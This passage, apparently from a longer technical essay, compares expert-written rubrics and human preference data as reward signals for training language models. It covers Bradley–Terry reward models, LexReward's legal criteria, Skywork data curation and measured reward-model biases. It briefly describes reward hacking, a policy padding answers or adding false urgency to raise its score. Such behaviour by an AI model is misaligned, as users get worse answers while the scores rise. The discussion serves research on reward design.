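# Expert Taxonomies and Preference Data as Sources of Reward for Language Models

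## Two ways to tell a model what a good answer is

Developers train a large language model in stages. In the first and longest stage, the model learns to continue text. It can then finish a sentence in many ways, few of them useful to someone who has asked a question. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been through the first stage, continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then adds the governor of Florida, an executive order and a remark about what kind of year 2009 was. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later stages, gives only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

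Part of that later training uses a reward, a number that measures how good one of the model's answers was. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. To produce the reward, experts can list the qualities that matter in their field, and a scoring procedure can check each answer against the list. Alternatively, people can choose between two answers, and a second model can learn to predict their choices. Training on people's choices is the older practice, and Lambert credits it with much of the success of ChatGPT's release. Most of the work that uses expert lists as a reward dates from 2025 and 2026.

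In a typical round of training on reward, the policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, with some randomness in the choice of words, so a second attempt would come out differently. The scoring procedure gives the answer a number, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. The reward applies to the answer as a whole, whereas a simpler method trains the model to reproduce an example text word by word. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because a learned reward is accurate only for answers that resemble the ones it was learned from.

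Many of the experiments on expert criteria use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a version of this procedure introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer gets the same score, none is above average and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often this happens with a pass-or-fail reward. A policy that succeeds one time in ten and writes eight answers per prompt will fail with all eight on 43% of prompts. In the paper's experiments on rewriting search queries, a pass-or-fail reward gave differing scores in only 6.5% of groups, compared with 44% for a graded reward that combined search results with an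 expert rubric. A useful reward therefore has to separate a slightly better answer from a slightly worse one, even when both are poor.

### Fields without an answer key

For mathematics and programming, a program can score an answer by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running the code against a set of tests. Such rewards are precise and easy to compute, but *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that their usefulness depends on having a verifiable truth to check against.

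A legal question may have a correct outcome, and a program could check whether the policy reached it, but an answer can pass that check and still serve a client badly. *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study of reward for Chinese legal models, lists faults that such a check would miss: incomplete reasoning behind a right conclusion, omission of a decisive fact, citation of the wrong statute, and a fluent explanation that no lawyer could rely on.

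In medicine, several answers to the same question can be acceptable, though they may differ in completeness, tone and how safely a patient could act on them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats this as normal in professional work, where a verdict draws on many considerations, some of them subjective. With writing, there may be no correct answer. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different model, and asks which is better. A test suite can't settle that question, so somebody has to judge, and the policy has to receive that judgement as a number.

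### Choices between answers

Preference data record which of two or more answers people, or a model standing in for them, chose. Choices are attractive to collect because judging an answer is easier than writing one. Lambert points out in his lecture that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves.

The best-known early use is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors, chosen through a screening test. The contractors first wrote example answers, which were used to train the initial policy, and then ranked the outputs of several models on about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used those rankings to train a preference reward model, which gives each answer a single score and is fitted so that the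 answers people chose score higher than the ones they rejected. The fitting usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of choosing one answer over another depend on the difference between their scores. The researchers then trained the policy to produce answers that score higher. The contractors preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but no such training.

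*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that doesn't need a separate reward model. DPO trains the policy directly on the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers that would be used to train a reward model, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

A contractor who picks one answer over another usually makes a holistic judgement, which means judging each answer as a whole, without a list of criteria. A holistic judgement can also be a score for a single answer. For example, Gunjal and colleagues used a baseline in which a language model read one answer at a time and scored it from 1 to 10, with no criteria.

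### Written criteria

The other kind of signal begins with a domain taxonomy, an organised list of the qualities that make an answer good in one field, drawn up with experts. The legal experts who worked with Cai and colleagues grouped the qualities of a good legal answer into three categories: how it is written, which legal elements it contains (the parties, facts, statutes and decision), and whether its reasoning is coherent.

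A taxonomy can be used for scoring once someone has broken it into criteria, each a checkable statement about an answer, such as "cites the applicable statute". A rubric is a set of criteria with weights or levels, used to score an answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rubrics by how finely they divide the criteria. An analytic rubric gives a separate graded score for each of several dimensions. An atomic rubric reduces every criterion to a statement that an answer either meets or does not. If the criteria are fine enough, the grader never has to judge the answer as a whole, and the total score comes from adding up the results for each criterion.

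A policy in training produces far too many answers for experts to check against each criterion, so a language model, called the judge (or verifier in some papers), usually checks them. Some criteria can be scored without a judge. For example, Cai and colleagues score writing style by a fixed statistical comparison with authentic court documents, and use a judge where the score depends on the question as well as the answer.

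Rubrics also differ in scope. A domain taxonomy applies one list of criteria to a whole field, while an instance-specific rubric applies to a single prompt. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, uses instance-specific rubrics. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten for each. Writing them takes a great deal of expert time, which explains much of the interest in having models write criteria instead.

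### Who judges, and in what form

A developer chooses separately who judges what a good answer is and what form that judgement takes. The judges can be specialists, contractors, members of the public, or a language model standing in for any of them. Any of these sources can provide either written criteria or choices between answers.

Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT follows mostly the preferences of their own contractors and researchers, not any broader notion of human values. But the method doesn't require contractors. A hospital could show pairs of answers to its consultants and train the same kind of reward model on their choices. OpenAI also gave its contractors pages of written instructions on ranking answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. In his lecture, Lambert describes these instructions as the specification that really shaped the labels, though the reward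 model learned only from the rankings.

Criteria, for their part, need no expert author. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics for some 20,000 medical prompts and about as many scientific ones, working from reference answers that stood in for expert supervision. They also ran a smaller experiment that comes close to separating source from form. They trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, changing only where the reward came from, and tested them on 1,000 others:

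| What the judge had to go on during training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| No criteria and no reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer, no criteria | 31.7% |
| Criteria a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Criteria a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Physicians' criteria and well-informed machine-written criteria performed about equally well. Using either a list of criteria or a reference answer added around eight points compared with giving a score with neither, and using both added twelve. The list format and the knowledge behind it therefore each seem to help. However, HealthBench itself scores answers against physicians' criteria, so a policy trained on criteria may have an advantage there that it would not have with a patient.

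Each form can also be converted into the other. Cai and colleagues used their experts' rubrics to score answers from a pool of models, paired answers with different scores, and trained both a policy (through DPO) and a family of reward models on the pairs. They did this because the rubrics often gave the same score to answers of different quality, and they hoped that a model trained on the pairs would learn finer distinctions. These reward models are preference reward models, but nobody had to choose between two answers to create their training data. In the other direction, Chen and colleagues describe a group of methods that start from preferred and rejected answers and use the differences to work out what criteria would explain the choice. Bansal and colleagues start from expert judgments of single examples rather than pairs. Their experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries and explained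 each grade, and the explanations became a rubric with four weighted criteria.

If physicians' criteria perform better than contractors' choices in a study, the reason may be the use of criteria or the fact that physicians wrote them. Only a comparison in which the same people supply both the criteria and the choices can separate these explanations.

### An example: warfarin and ibuprofen

An invented case makes the difference between the forms easier to see. A patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a language model whether it is all right to take ibuprofen for a sore back. Suppose that clinicians have drawn up a small taxonomy for questions about painkillers and blood thinners, with four criteria. Each has a weight, and a judge marks it as met or not met, much as in HealthBench, where, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes it, every criterion has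 a point value and a note of whether the answer met it. (HealthBench also allows negative points. The invented taxonomy has none.)

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the bleeding risk | 5 | met | met |
| Offers an alternative | 3 | met | met |
| Refers the patient to the prescriber | 3 | met | met |
| Lists warning signs | 2 | met | not met |

Answer A meets all four criteria, in one long list that gives every item the same prominence. Answer B leaves out the warning signs but opens with the urgent instruction to hold off on the ibuprofen until the patient has spoken to the prescriber. Three of the four clinicians who read both answers prefer B.

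Here, clinicians supplied both the criteria and the choice. The two differ only in form, yet they conflict.

How much weight to give the taxonomy and the clinicians' choices depends first on what each covers. The taxonomy has no entry for putting the urgent thing first, so Answer B gets no credit for doing so. The clinicians' choices reflect the order of the answer, its length, its tone, and anything else they noticed, but the record contains only three votes for B and one for A. It doesn't include their reasons, so we can't tell whether the three who chose B did so for the same one.

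Both signals may also vary with the evaluator. A different judge might decide that "ask your doctor" is too vague to count as a referral to the prescriber, and a different group of four clinicians might split two and two.

Both rewards only approximate the quality of an answer, so a policy trained hard on either one can learn to raise its reward without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. A policy trained on the taxonomy might add a list of warning signs to every reply, including replies to patients who need one clear sentence. If the reward comes from the clinicians' choices, the policy might open every reply with an urgent instruction, whether or not anything is urgent.

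## How comparisons become a score, and what the score hides

The clinicians in the warfarin example cast three votes for Answer B and one for Answer A. A preference reward model has to turn votes like these into scores.

### From votes to a number

Developers collect the votes in different forms. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from the early development of Claude with no midpoint, which forces a choice. Most developers discard the finer grades and keep only a chosen answer and a rejected one. A clinician who prefers B because it is slightly clearer therefore counts the same as one who rejects A because they think it could put the patient in hospital.

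The reward model is usually a language model with a different final layer. It turns the prompt and the answer into a long list of numbers, called the hidden representation, and the final layer computes a weighted sum of them. That sum is the answer's score, r. The Bradley–Terry model then links scores to choices:

P(B chosen over A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = r(B) − r(A)

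If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. If B scores 1 point higher, it predicts that 73% of people will choose B, and if B scores 2 points higher, it predicts 88%.

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the recorded choice, which equals ln(1 + exp(−d)), where d is now the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. The loss is 0.13 when d is 2 and 2.13 when d is −2. Pairs that the model gets badly wrong therefore change its parameters most.

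For the warfarin answers, the total loss over the four votes is 3 ln(1 + exp(−d)) + ln(1 + exp(d)), where d is B's score minus A's. The loss is smallest when the predicted probability of choosing B is three quarters. The odds are then three to one, so d is ln 3, or about 1.10. The model keeps only this difference from the four votes, and the reasons for choosing B are lost.

The gap between the scores of answers A and B doesn't show whether either answer is good, since two dangerous answers could produce the same gap as two excellent ones. Scores of 1.10 and 0 fit the votes exactly as well as 101.10 and 100. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains that comparisons determine the scores only up to an added constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. This does little harm in training, where the policy's answers compete with other answers to the same prompt.

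Four votes are also very little evidence. A two–two split would give a gap of zero, and a unanimous vote would give no finite gap, because a larger one would always fit better. In practice, the same parameters score every answer in the dataset, so votes on other prompts also affect this gap.

### Regularities that nobody named

Because a reward model shares its parameters across comparisons, it can learn patterns that no one wrote down. Suppose that clinicians, over thousands of prompts, tend to choose answers that put the urgent instruction first. If the model's hidden representation encodes the order of an answer's contents, the model can lower its loss by scoring those answers higher. With a taxonomy, someone would have to notice the pattern and add a criterion for it. Emphasis and tone can affect the score in the same way if they recur in the choices and the model can detect them.

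Some of these regularities are unwelcome. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) scored 4,800 answers with five reward models and measured how typical each answer was of a particular language model's writing, compared with a panel of other models. Scores correlated with that typicality for every reward model. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models, or 4% to 16% of the variation in how the reward model ranked the answers. Probably no annotator meant to favour one language model's style. Fein and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from preference datasets full of text by the same few model families, but they didn't test this directly.

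### People who disagree for different reasons

If the three clinicians who chose B had different reasons, the reward model can distinguish those reasons only if the data happens to include other pairs where they would lead to different choices, such as a short, cold answer paired with a long, kind one.

The Bradley–Terry model also treats the dissenting vote of the clinician who chose A as noise around a shared opinion, even if that clinician has a considered view that patients need the warning signs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes the strong assumption behind this, that every answer has one true value and annotators differ because each adds a random personal bias to it. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) notes that the model in its standard form treats all annotators as identical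 and equally noisy.

A small case shows what this can do. Take 100 clinicians, half of whom put urgency first and half completeness:

| Clinicians | B's lead over A in their own judgement | Share choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 who put urgency first | +2 | 88% |
| 50 who put completeness first | −2 | 12% |
| All 100, pooled | 0 (fitted) | 50% |

The fitted gap is zero, the same as if 100 clinicians had tossed coins, yet almost everyone in the table has a clear preference. If the urgency group had 60 members and the other group had 40, the pooled share choosing B would be 58% and the fitted gap would be 0.31, indicating a mild preference that neither group has.

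Collecting more pairwise votes would not reveal the two groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers.

Pooling comparisons among many answers amounts to holding an election. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reproduces a theorem that, given unlimited data on every pair, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by the share of head-to-head votes each wins against the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes reward learning as implicit aggregation because the developer adopts a voting rule by choosing a loss function.

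A single score also can't represent preferences that run in a circle. Suppose three clinicians rank three answers A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Each clinician is consistent, but the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, always by two votes to one. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. One person's choices can also form a circle if a different quality decides each comparison. Lambert traces the justification for a single score to von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem, which requires, among other conditions, that preferences never run in a circle. In his view, human preferences meet essentially none of those conditions.

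Some variants of the model allow for differences between people. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* describes one that multiplies the score gap by a reliability factor for each annotator, which gives less weight to people whose votes are inconsistent. This helps when some annotators are careless, but not with the two groups in the table, because a positive factor can change the size of the shared gap for one person but can't reverse it. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a dataset of mental healthcare questions annotated by clinicians, uses a hierarchical version with parameters for each annotator to preserve differences such as how individuals break ties. Fitting those parameters requires a record of who gave which label.

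### Length and style

Suppose clinicians choose the longer answer in 70% of pairs, because they value completeness and complete answers tend to be long. A reward model that used only length could give the longer answer a bonus of ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and reduce its average loss from 0.69 to 0.61. Length is a valid predictor in these data, so the model learns it. This becomes a problem when a policy writes long answers that aren't complete, because they get the bonus too.

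This is confounding, because two features occur together and the votes don't show which one people cared about. Only pairs in which one feature appears without the other, such as a short complete answer against a long empty one, can separate them. According to Lamparth and colleagues, many different reward functions can explain the same choices, and a larger sample doesn't remove the ambiguity. Other superficial features can cause the same problem. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks (as in "Sure!") and the asterisks that produce bold type.

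Recent measurements suggest that the problem is still serious. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs in which style and substance conflict. In the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where the wrong answer is better presented, the models picked the right answer 52.5% of the time on average. On conflicting pairs drawn from public votes on the Arena website, they agreed with the voters in 20% to 51% of cases, and four of the five scored below 40%. These pairs are deliberately difficult, so the figures don't give an overall error rate, but they show that several of these models usually follow style when it conflicts with people's preferences.

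Liu, Miao and colleagues then edited only the final layer's weights to reduce the influence of attributes such as length and confidence. Average accuracy rose by 8 points on RM-Bench's hard pairs and by 18 on the Arena pairs. At least part of the bias is therefore simple enough to remove without retraining the model.

Reward models can be biased against long answers as well as towards them. Fein and colleagues took school mathematics questions and generated a correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 185, and a padded correct one of about 475. An older reward model, built on a language model called DeBERTa, did no better than chance at scoring the short correct answer above the incorrect one, but usually scored the padded correct answer above it. Several newer models were more likely to score the incorrect answer higher when the correct one was padded. Their developers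 had curated the training data to remove the bias towards length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect.

The wording of an answer also mattered. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. This bias would be awkward in medicine, where a careful answer often has to express doubt. However, most of these tests used questions with a known answer, and it's harder to say how long or hedged an open-ended answer should be.

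### Skywork-Reward-V2 and the curation of preference data

If the model learns whatever is in the choices, an obvious remedy is to improve them, and there is room to do so. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran a separate reward model over five open preference datasets. In four of them, the reward model agreed with the recorded choice in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Some of the disagreement may be the reward model's fault, but they suggest that some choices were arbitrary or were between nearly identical answers. Agreement was higher in the fifth dataset, which consisted of programming tasks, perhaps because faults in code are easier to see.

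In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attempted the largest such clean-up. They gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and filtered them in two stages.

The first stage covered about a million pairs over eight rounds. For each pair, a language model described the task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, which qualities a user would want, and how to judge answers to that prompt. For a smaller set, human annotators checked these descriptions and chose the better answer. They could use search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves. The team trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it against the human labels. Where the reward model was wrong or had low confidence, the team retrieved similar pairs from the pool, and a group of language models labelled them, using human-labelled examples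 as a guide.

The second stage was automated. The team kept pairs whose recorded choice matched that of the best reward model so far and sent the others to language-model judges. A second reward model, trained only on pairs that people had verified, provided another check. About 26 million pairs remained.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues used these comparisons to train eight reward models of up to 8 billion parameters, using only the standard Bradley–Terry loss. The strongest averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters. On the hard pairs in RM-Bench, the two models scored 86.5 and 54.0, respectively.

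Their ablations, which remove one ingredient at a time, suggest that curation is the cause. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs gave no improvement over the initial model, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the previous best. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points in the first round, and human curation added 2.3. The team had the resources to test these components only in that round, so the size of each effect over the whole process is less certain.

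Curation didn't remove the biases. The smallest Skywork model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored only 54.8 on the same hard pairs after training on the same data, so resistance to style seems to depend on model size too. The 1.7-billion-parameter version, one of the five that Liu, Miao and colleagues tested, agreed with the Arena voters in 23% of the conflicting pairs. Fein and colleagues tested three Skywork models. On questions that the strongest of the three could answer correctly, it still preferred a wrong answer 31% of the time if the user had suggested it.

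The filter may also remove legitimate minority views along with careless labels, because either can contradict the current reward model and the votes look the same in both cases. In one experiment, the team reversed the recorded choices in discarded pairs and added those pairs to the training data, which raised the average score to 88.6. The reversed labels evidently agree better with the benchmarks, but that doesn't prove the original annotators were wrong. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may miss minority preferences, because annotators followed set guidelines instead of their own taste.

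Those guidelines make it harder to contrast preferences with criteria, because annotators had written instructions for judging each particular prompt, much like an instance-specific rubric. Skywork's success is therefore good evidence for learning from carefully made choices, but weaker evidence for holistic judgement, since the annotators used written criteria to help them choose.

### The question changes the choices

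Another Skywork experiment varied the information and tools that annotators were given. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the reward model's average score from 71.0 to 71.4. When they also had the descriptions and guidelines, the score reached 72.1, and with the full procedure, including search engines and other tools, it reached 74.2. The same people labeled comparable sets of pairs each time, so what a reward model learns depends partly on how the developer sets up the task.

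In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues studied this dependence in a simple driving game where they knew the true reward. Each move subtracted a point, a coin added one, and reaching the destination added 50. After learning the rules, participants compared pairs of short paths. A person could judge a path by the points it collected (partial return) or by how far its moves fell short of the best available ones (regret). The two can conflict, since a path may pick up a coin while heading away from the destination. Either measure can replace the score in the Bradley–Terry logistic formula.

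Ten people trained to use partial return made choices that fit it significantly better than an untrained group's choices did, and the same was true of ten people trained to use regret. The researchers also tried changing only the question, with nine people per version, from "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Both new wordings shifted choices in the intended direction, but the effects were small, and only the one for immediate outcomes was statistically significant. In a variant of the game that involved chance, a question designed to encourage a third way of judging instead made choices fit regret significantly better.

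Choices that fit the assumed model more closely didn't always produce a better reward. People trained to use partial return made choices that fit the model well, but the rewards learned from those choices were comparatively poor.

The study used small groups judging paths on a grid, and according to the study, the differences between its preference models largely disappear when a language model gives a single answer. It can't show how much the question's wording matters for medical or legal text, but it does give a reason to record the wording along with the votes. The four clinicians might split differently if asked which answer they would want a patient to act on that night, and a gap of 1.10 would look the same whichever question they had answered.

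## How an expert taxonomy becomes a score

A preference reward model infers a score from people's choices. With a taxonomy, experts first describe a good answer; lawyers might ask for precise language or sound reasoning. A computer can't measure these qualities directly, so the developer has to choose something measurable to stand in for them. LexReward, the framework that Cai and colleagues built for Chinese legal answers, is a useful example because its paper includes the scoring formulas and the judge's instructions.

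### Thirteen criteria for a legal answer

The legal experts behind LexReward drew one set of requirements for a good legal answer from their own knowledge. They drew another from the errors they found when comparing several language models' answers to legal benchmark questions with reference answers. They then merged the two sets.

The second step helps because models make mistakes that lawyers may not think to warn about. A lawyer describing good work would probably not mention that it shouldn't invent a party to the case, but LexReward instructs its judge to penalise this. The drawback is that the errors come from the particular models whose outputs the experts read, and later models may fail in other ways.

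The resulting taxonomy has three dimensions. Style has five criteria: precise legal terms, no unwarranted subjective judgements, cohesion between sentences, clear sentence structure, and appropriate combinations of words. Element has four, one for each kind of content an answer needs: subjects (the parties and their roles), facts, statutes and decisions. Chain covers the reasoning that connects this content and has four criteria: order, completeness, correctness and non-redundancy. An answer could therefore contain all the right information and do well on Element, but do badly on Chain because the information doesn't support its conclusion.

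### Style as resemblance to court judgments

To score Style, Cai and colleagues measured five features of the writing in 1,000 real Chinese court judgments. A program then measures the same features in an answer and calculates how far each one is from the judgments.

| What the experts meant | What the program compares with the judgments |
|---|---|
| Precise legal terms | The relative frequencies of terms in a legal dictionary |
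| No unwarranted subjective judgements | The relative frequencies of words in a sentiment dictionary |
| Cohesion between sentences | The share of words that are conjunctions (1.91% in the judgments) |
| Clear sentence structure | The average sentence length (64.7 characters) and its standard deviation (45.3) |
| Appropriate combinations of words | The share of three- to six-word sequences that also occur in at least ten judgments |

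For the two dictionary features, the discrepancy d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

d = Σ P(t) × ln(P(t) / Q(t))

P(t) is term t's share of all the legal terms in the judgments, and Q(t) is its share of those in the answer. The sum runs over every term in the dictionary. If all the shares match, d is zero. If the answer doesn't contain a term, the program sets Q(t) to 10⁻¹⁰ to avoid dividing by zero. Leaving out a term that makes up 1% of the legal terms in the judgments therefore adds about 0.18 to d, even if the term has nothing to do with the case.

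The other three features use Euclidean distance. If an answer's sentences average 30 characters with a standard deviation of 15, its distance from the judgments is √((64.7 − 30)² + (45.3 − 15)²), or about 46.1.

These numbers are on very different scales, so the program divides each discrepancy by s, the average discrepancy for 986 real documents from the same collection. For sentence structure, s is 26.06, and the answer with short sentences gets 46.1 / 26.06, or 1.77. The Style reward is the average of the five normalised discrepancies with a minus sign in front:

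Style reward = −(d₁/s₁ + d₂/s₂ + d₃/s₃ + d₄/s₄ + d₅/s₅) / 5

This reward takes little compute and always gives the same answer the same score. But it treats good style as resemblance to existing court judgments, and some of its measures capture that resemblance only loosely. The measure of subjective language compares the proportions of different sentiment words rather than their total number, so an answer with 50 such words can score the same as one with five. The cohesion measure rewards using conjunctions about as often as a court does, regardless of what they connect.

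Because the normalisation uses s, the average discrepancy of real documents, the average real document scores −1. An answer that matched the collection's averages on all five features would score 0, so a policy can outscore a typical judgment by matching those averages more closely than individual judgments do.

Cai and colleagues also considered measuring pronoun frequency, but dropped it because it did little to separate authentic texts from generated ones. That criterion tests whether a court wrote the text, which is different from whether the text is well written. The two are probably close for drafting judgments, since courts have settled conventions, but they differ when a tenant asks what to do about an eviction notice. The program scores the reply without using the question, so it would reward 65-character sentences and the vocabulary of a court.

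### Elements and reasoning steps

Element depends on both the question and the answer, so Cai and colleagues use the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a judge. It reads both, without a reference answer, and scores subjects, facts, statutes and decisions from 0 to 1.

Under the instructions, a reference to a statute scores very low if it only says "according to relevant law", low to medium if it names the law, and moderately if it gives only an article number. Giving both the name and the article number scores high, and also stating the rule's content scores highest. For facts, an amount of money loses more credit the further it is from the correct figure, with steps at errors of about 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%.

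The experts wanted answers to rest on the applicable law, but the scale mostly describes how fully an answer cites a law, and an answer can give the name, number and summary of the wrong article. The judge is also instructed to assess accuracy, but without a reference answer it has to rely on its own legal knowledge. When an answer includes a calculated amount, the judge likewise has to work out the correct figure itself before it can assess how far off the answer is.

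The paper describes the Element reward as the plain average of the four scores, but under the printed instructions the judge also weights the scores by their importance to the question and gives a weighted total. Suppose a question concerns only the statute and the outcome, and an answer scores 1 on both but 0.2 on subjects and facts. The plain average is 0.6. With weights of 0.4 each for statute and outcome and 0.1 each for subjects and facts, the total is 0.84. The judge also may not give full credit for a dimension merely because the question doesn't test it, so under a plain average an answer scores higher if it names parties and dates that nobody asked about.

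Chain is scored in two ways. Some tasks prescribe the steps of the reasoning. An analysis of a tort case, for example, might have to move from the parties and the dispute to liability, damages and the judgment. For these tasks, fixed rules check whether the required steps are present and in the right order, and whether any are repeated or conflict. Each violation lowers the score on the relevant criterion, and the four scores are averaged. In the taxonomy, "correctness" means legally valid reasoning, but the rule for it checks whether each step serves an appropriate function, which is easier to establish. A passage can therefore pass as a liability step even if its reasoning about liability is wrong.

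When a task prescribes no steps, a judge looks for defects in the steps extracted from the answer. It files each defect under one of the four criteria, names the steps involved and gives a reason, such as a missing causal link between a breach and a loss. The judge may report only defects it can clearly locate, and each defect only once. Correctness here means that the answer's own text supports the inferences, so an argument that relies consistently on a repealed statute could pass. Reasoning counts as sound if the judge can't locate a defect in it, and defects are harder to locate in a vague argument.

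### Adding up the criteria

Cai and colleagues keep the three dimensions apart. They train a separate policy for each and describe the choice of weights for a combined reward as an open problem. Most rubrics do produce a single number, usually by a weighted sum. In the version that Gunjal and colleagues use, the reward for an answer is:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight puts the reward between 0 and 1, so rewards are comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics.

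In the warfarin example, the weights are 5, 3, 3 and 2. Answer A meets every criterion and scores 13/13, or 1.00. Answer B misses only the warning signs and scores 11/13, or 0.85. The rubric therefore ranks A above B, although three of the four clinicians chose B.

Changing the weights wouldn't help, because A meets every criterion that B meets and one more, so it scores higher under any positive weights. The clinicians would have to add a fifth criterion for putting the urgent instruction first. If that criterion had a weight of 3, A would score 13/16 and B 14/16. Any weight above 2, the weight of the warning signs criterion, would put B ahead.

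Weights are hard to set. Gunjal and colleagues assigned them by hand to categories of criteria: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared the weights in 48 expert-written rubrics with a panel's view of which criteria were essential. Ten of the rubrics put more of the score on criteria the panel considered less essential. But the panel consisted of five expert profiles simulated by a language model, so the experts who wrote the rubrics may have been right in some of those cases.

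A sum also counts each criterion separately, even though some make sense only together. For example, summarising an article correctly is worth little if the article doesn't apply to the case. Chen and colleagues note that a flat sum doesn't account for such dependencies and gives undeserved credit.

In explicit aggregation, the judge scores each criterion separately and the formula then combines the scores. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole list, with a label for each criterion's importance, and gives the answer one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt and used rubrics of 7 to 20 items. At those sizes, explicit scoring takes 112 to 320 verdicts per prompt, compared with 16 for implicit scoring.

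Explicit aggregation lets a developer see which criterion lowered an answer's score. With implicit aggregation, the judge can consider how criteria interact, and might even give B credit for its opening line, but nobody can check how it arrived at the score. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results from the implicit method and found fixed weights somewhat brittle. Chen and colleagues cite a related finding that, when an answer has to be complete, judges that assess the whole answer with a detailed rubric do better than judges that check one item at a time, perhaps because checking items separately makes omissions harder to notice.

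In the earlier experiment, the policies that did best on HealthBench were trained on written criteria with implicit aggregation, meaning that a judge saw the criteria and gave one overall rating from 1 to 10 as the reward. The result supports giving a judge written criteria, but it isn't evidence for adding up separate verdicts.

### Why answers tie

Four criteria that are either met or not met allow 16 combinations, but the warfarin weights produce only ten different totals. An answer that only names the bleeding risk scores 5/13, and so does one that offers an alternative and lists warning signs without mentioning the risk. Equal weights would produce only five totals.

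Ties become more common as the policy improves. If it meets each of the four criteria 90% of the time, independently, and writes eight answers to each prompt, all eight will get full marks on about 3% of prompts. At 98% per criterion, this happens on 52% of prompts, and under GRPO the policy learns nothing from those. Chen and colleagues make the more general point that checking whether criteria are met separates poor answers from acceptable ones well, but does little to show which of two good answers is better.

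Ties also mattered when Cai and colleagues built their preference pairs from rubric scores. They discarded any question whose five answers all scored the same. For Element, 2,736 questions produced 2,244 pairs, so at least 492 questions, or 18%, produced none. Ties are the likely reason, even though the judge could award any score between 0 and 1.

Style hardly ever produces ties because it depends on continuous measurements, so the finest distinctions in LexReward come from the part least related to law. More criteria or more levels per criterion would also separate answers, as long as the extra distinctions reflect something an expert would care about.

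### One list, a template, or a rubric for every prompt

LexReward applies the same thirteen criteria to every legal answer. Other methods use a template for each type of task, or a new rubric for each prompt. This choice determines how much experts have to write and how much knowledge the judge needs.

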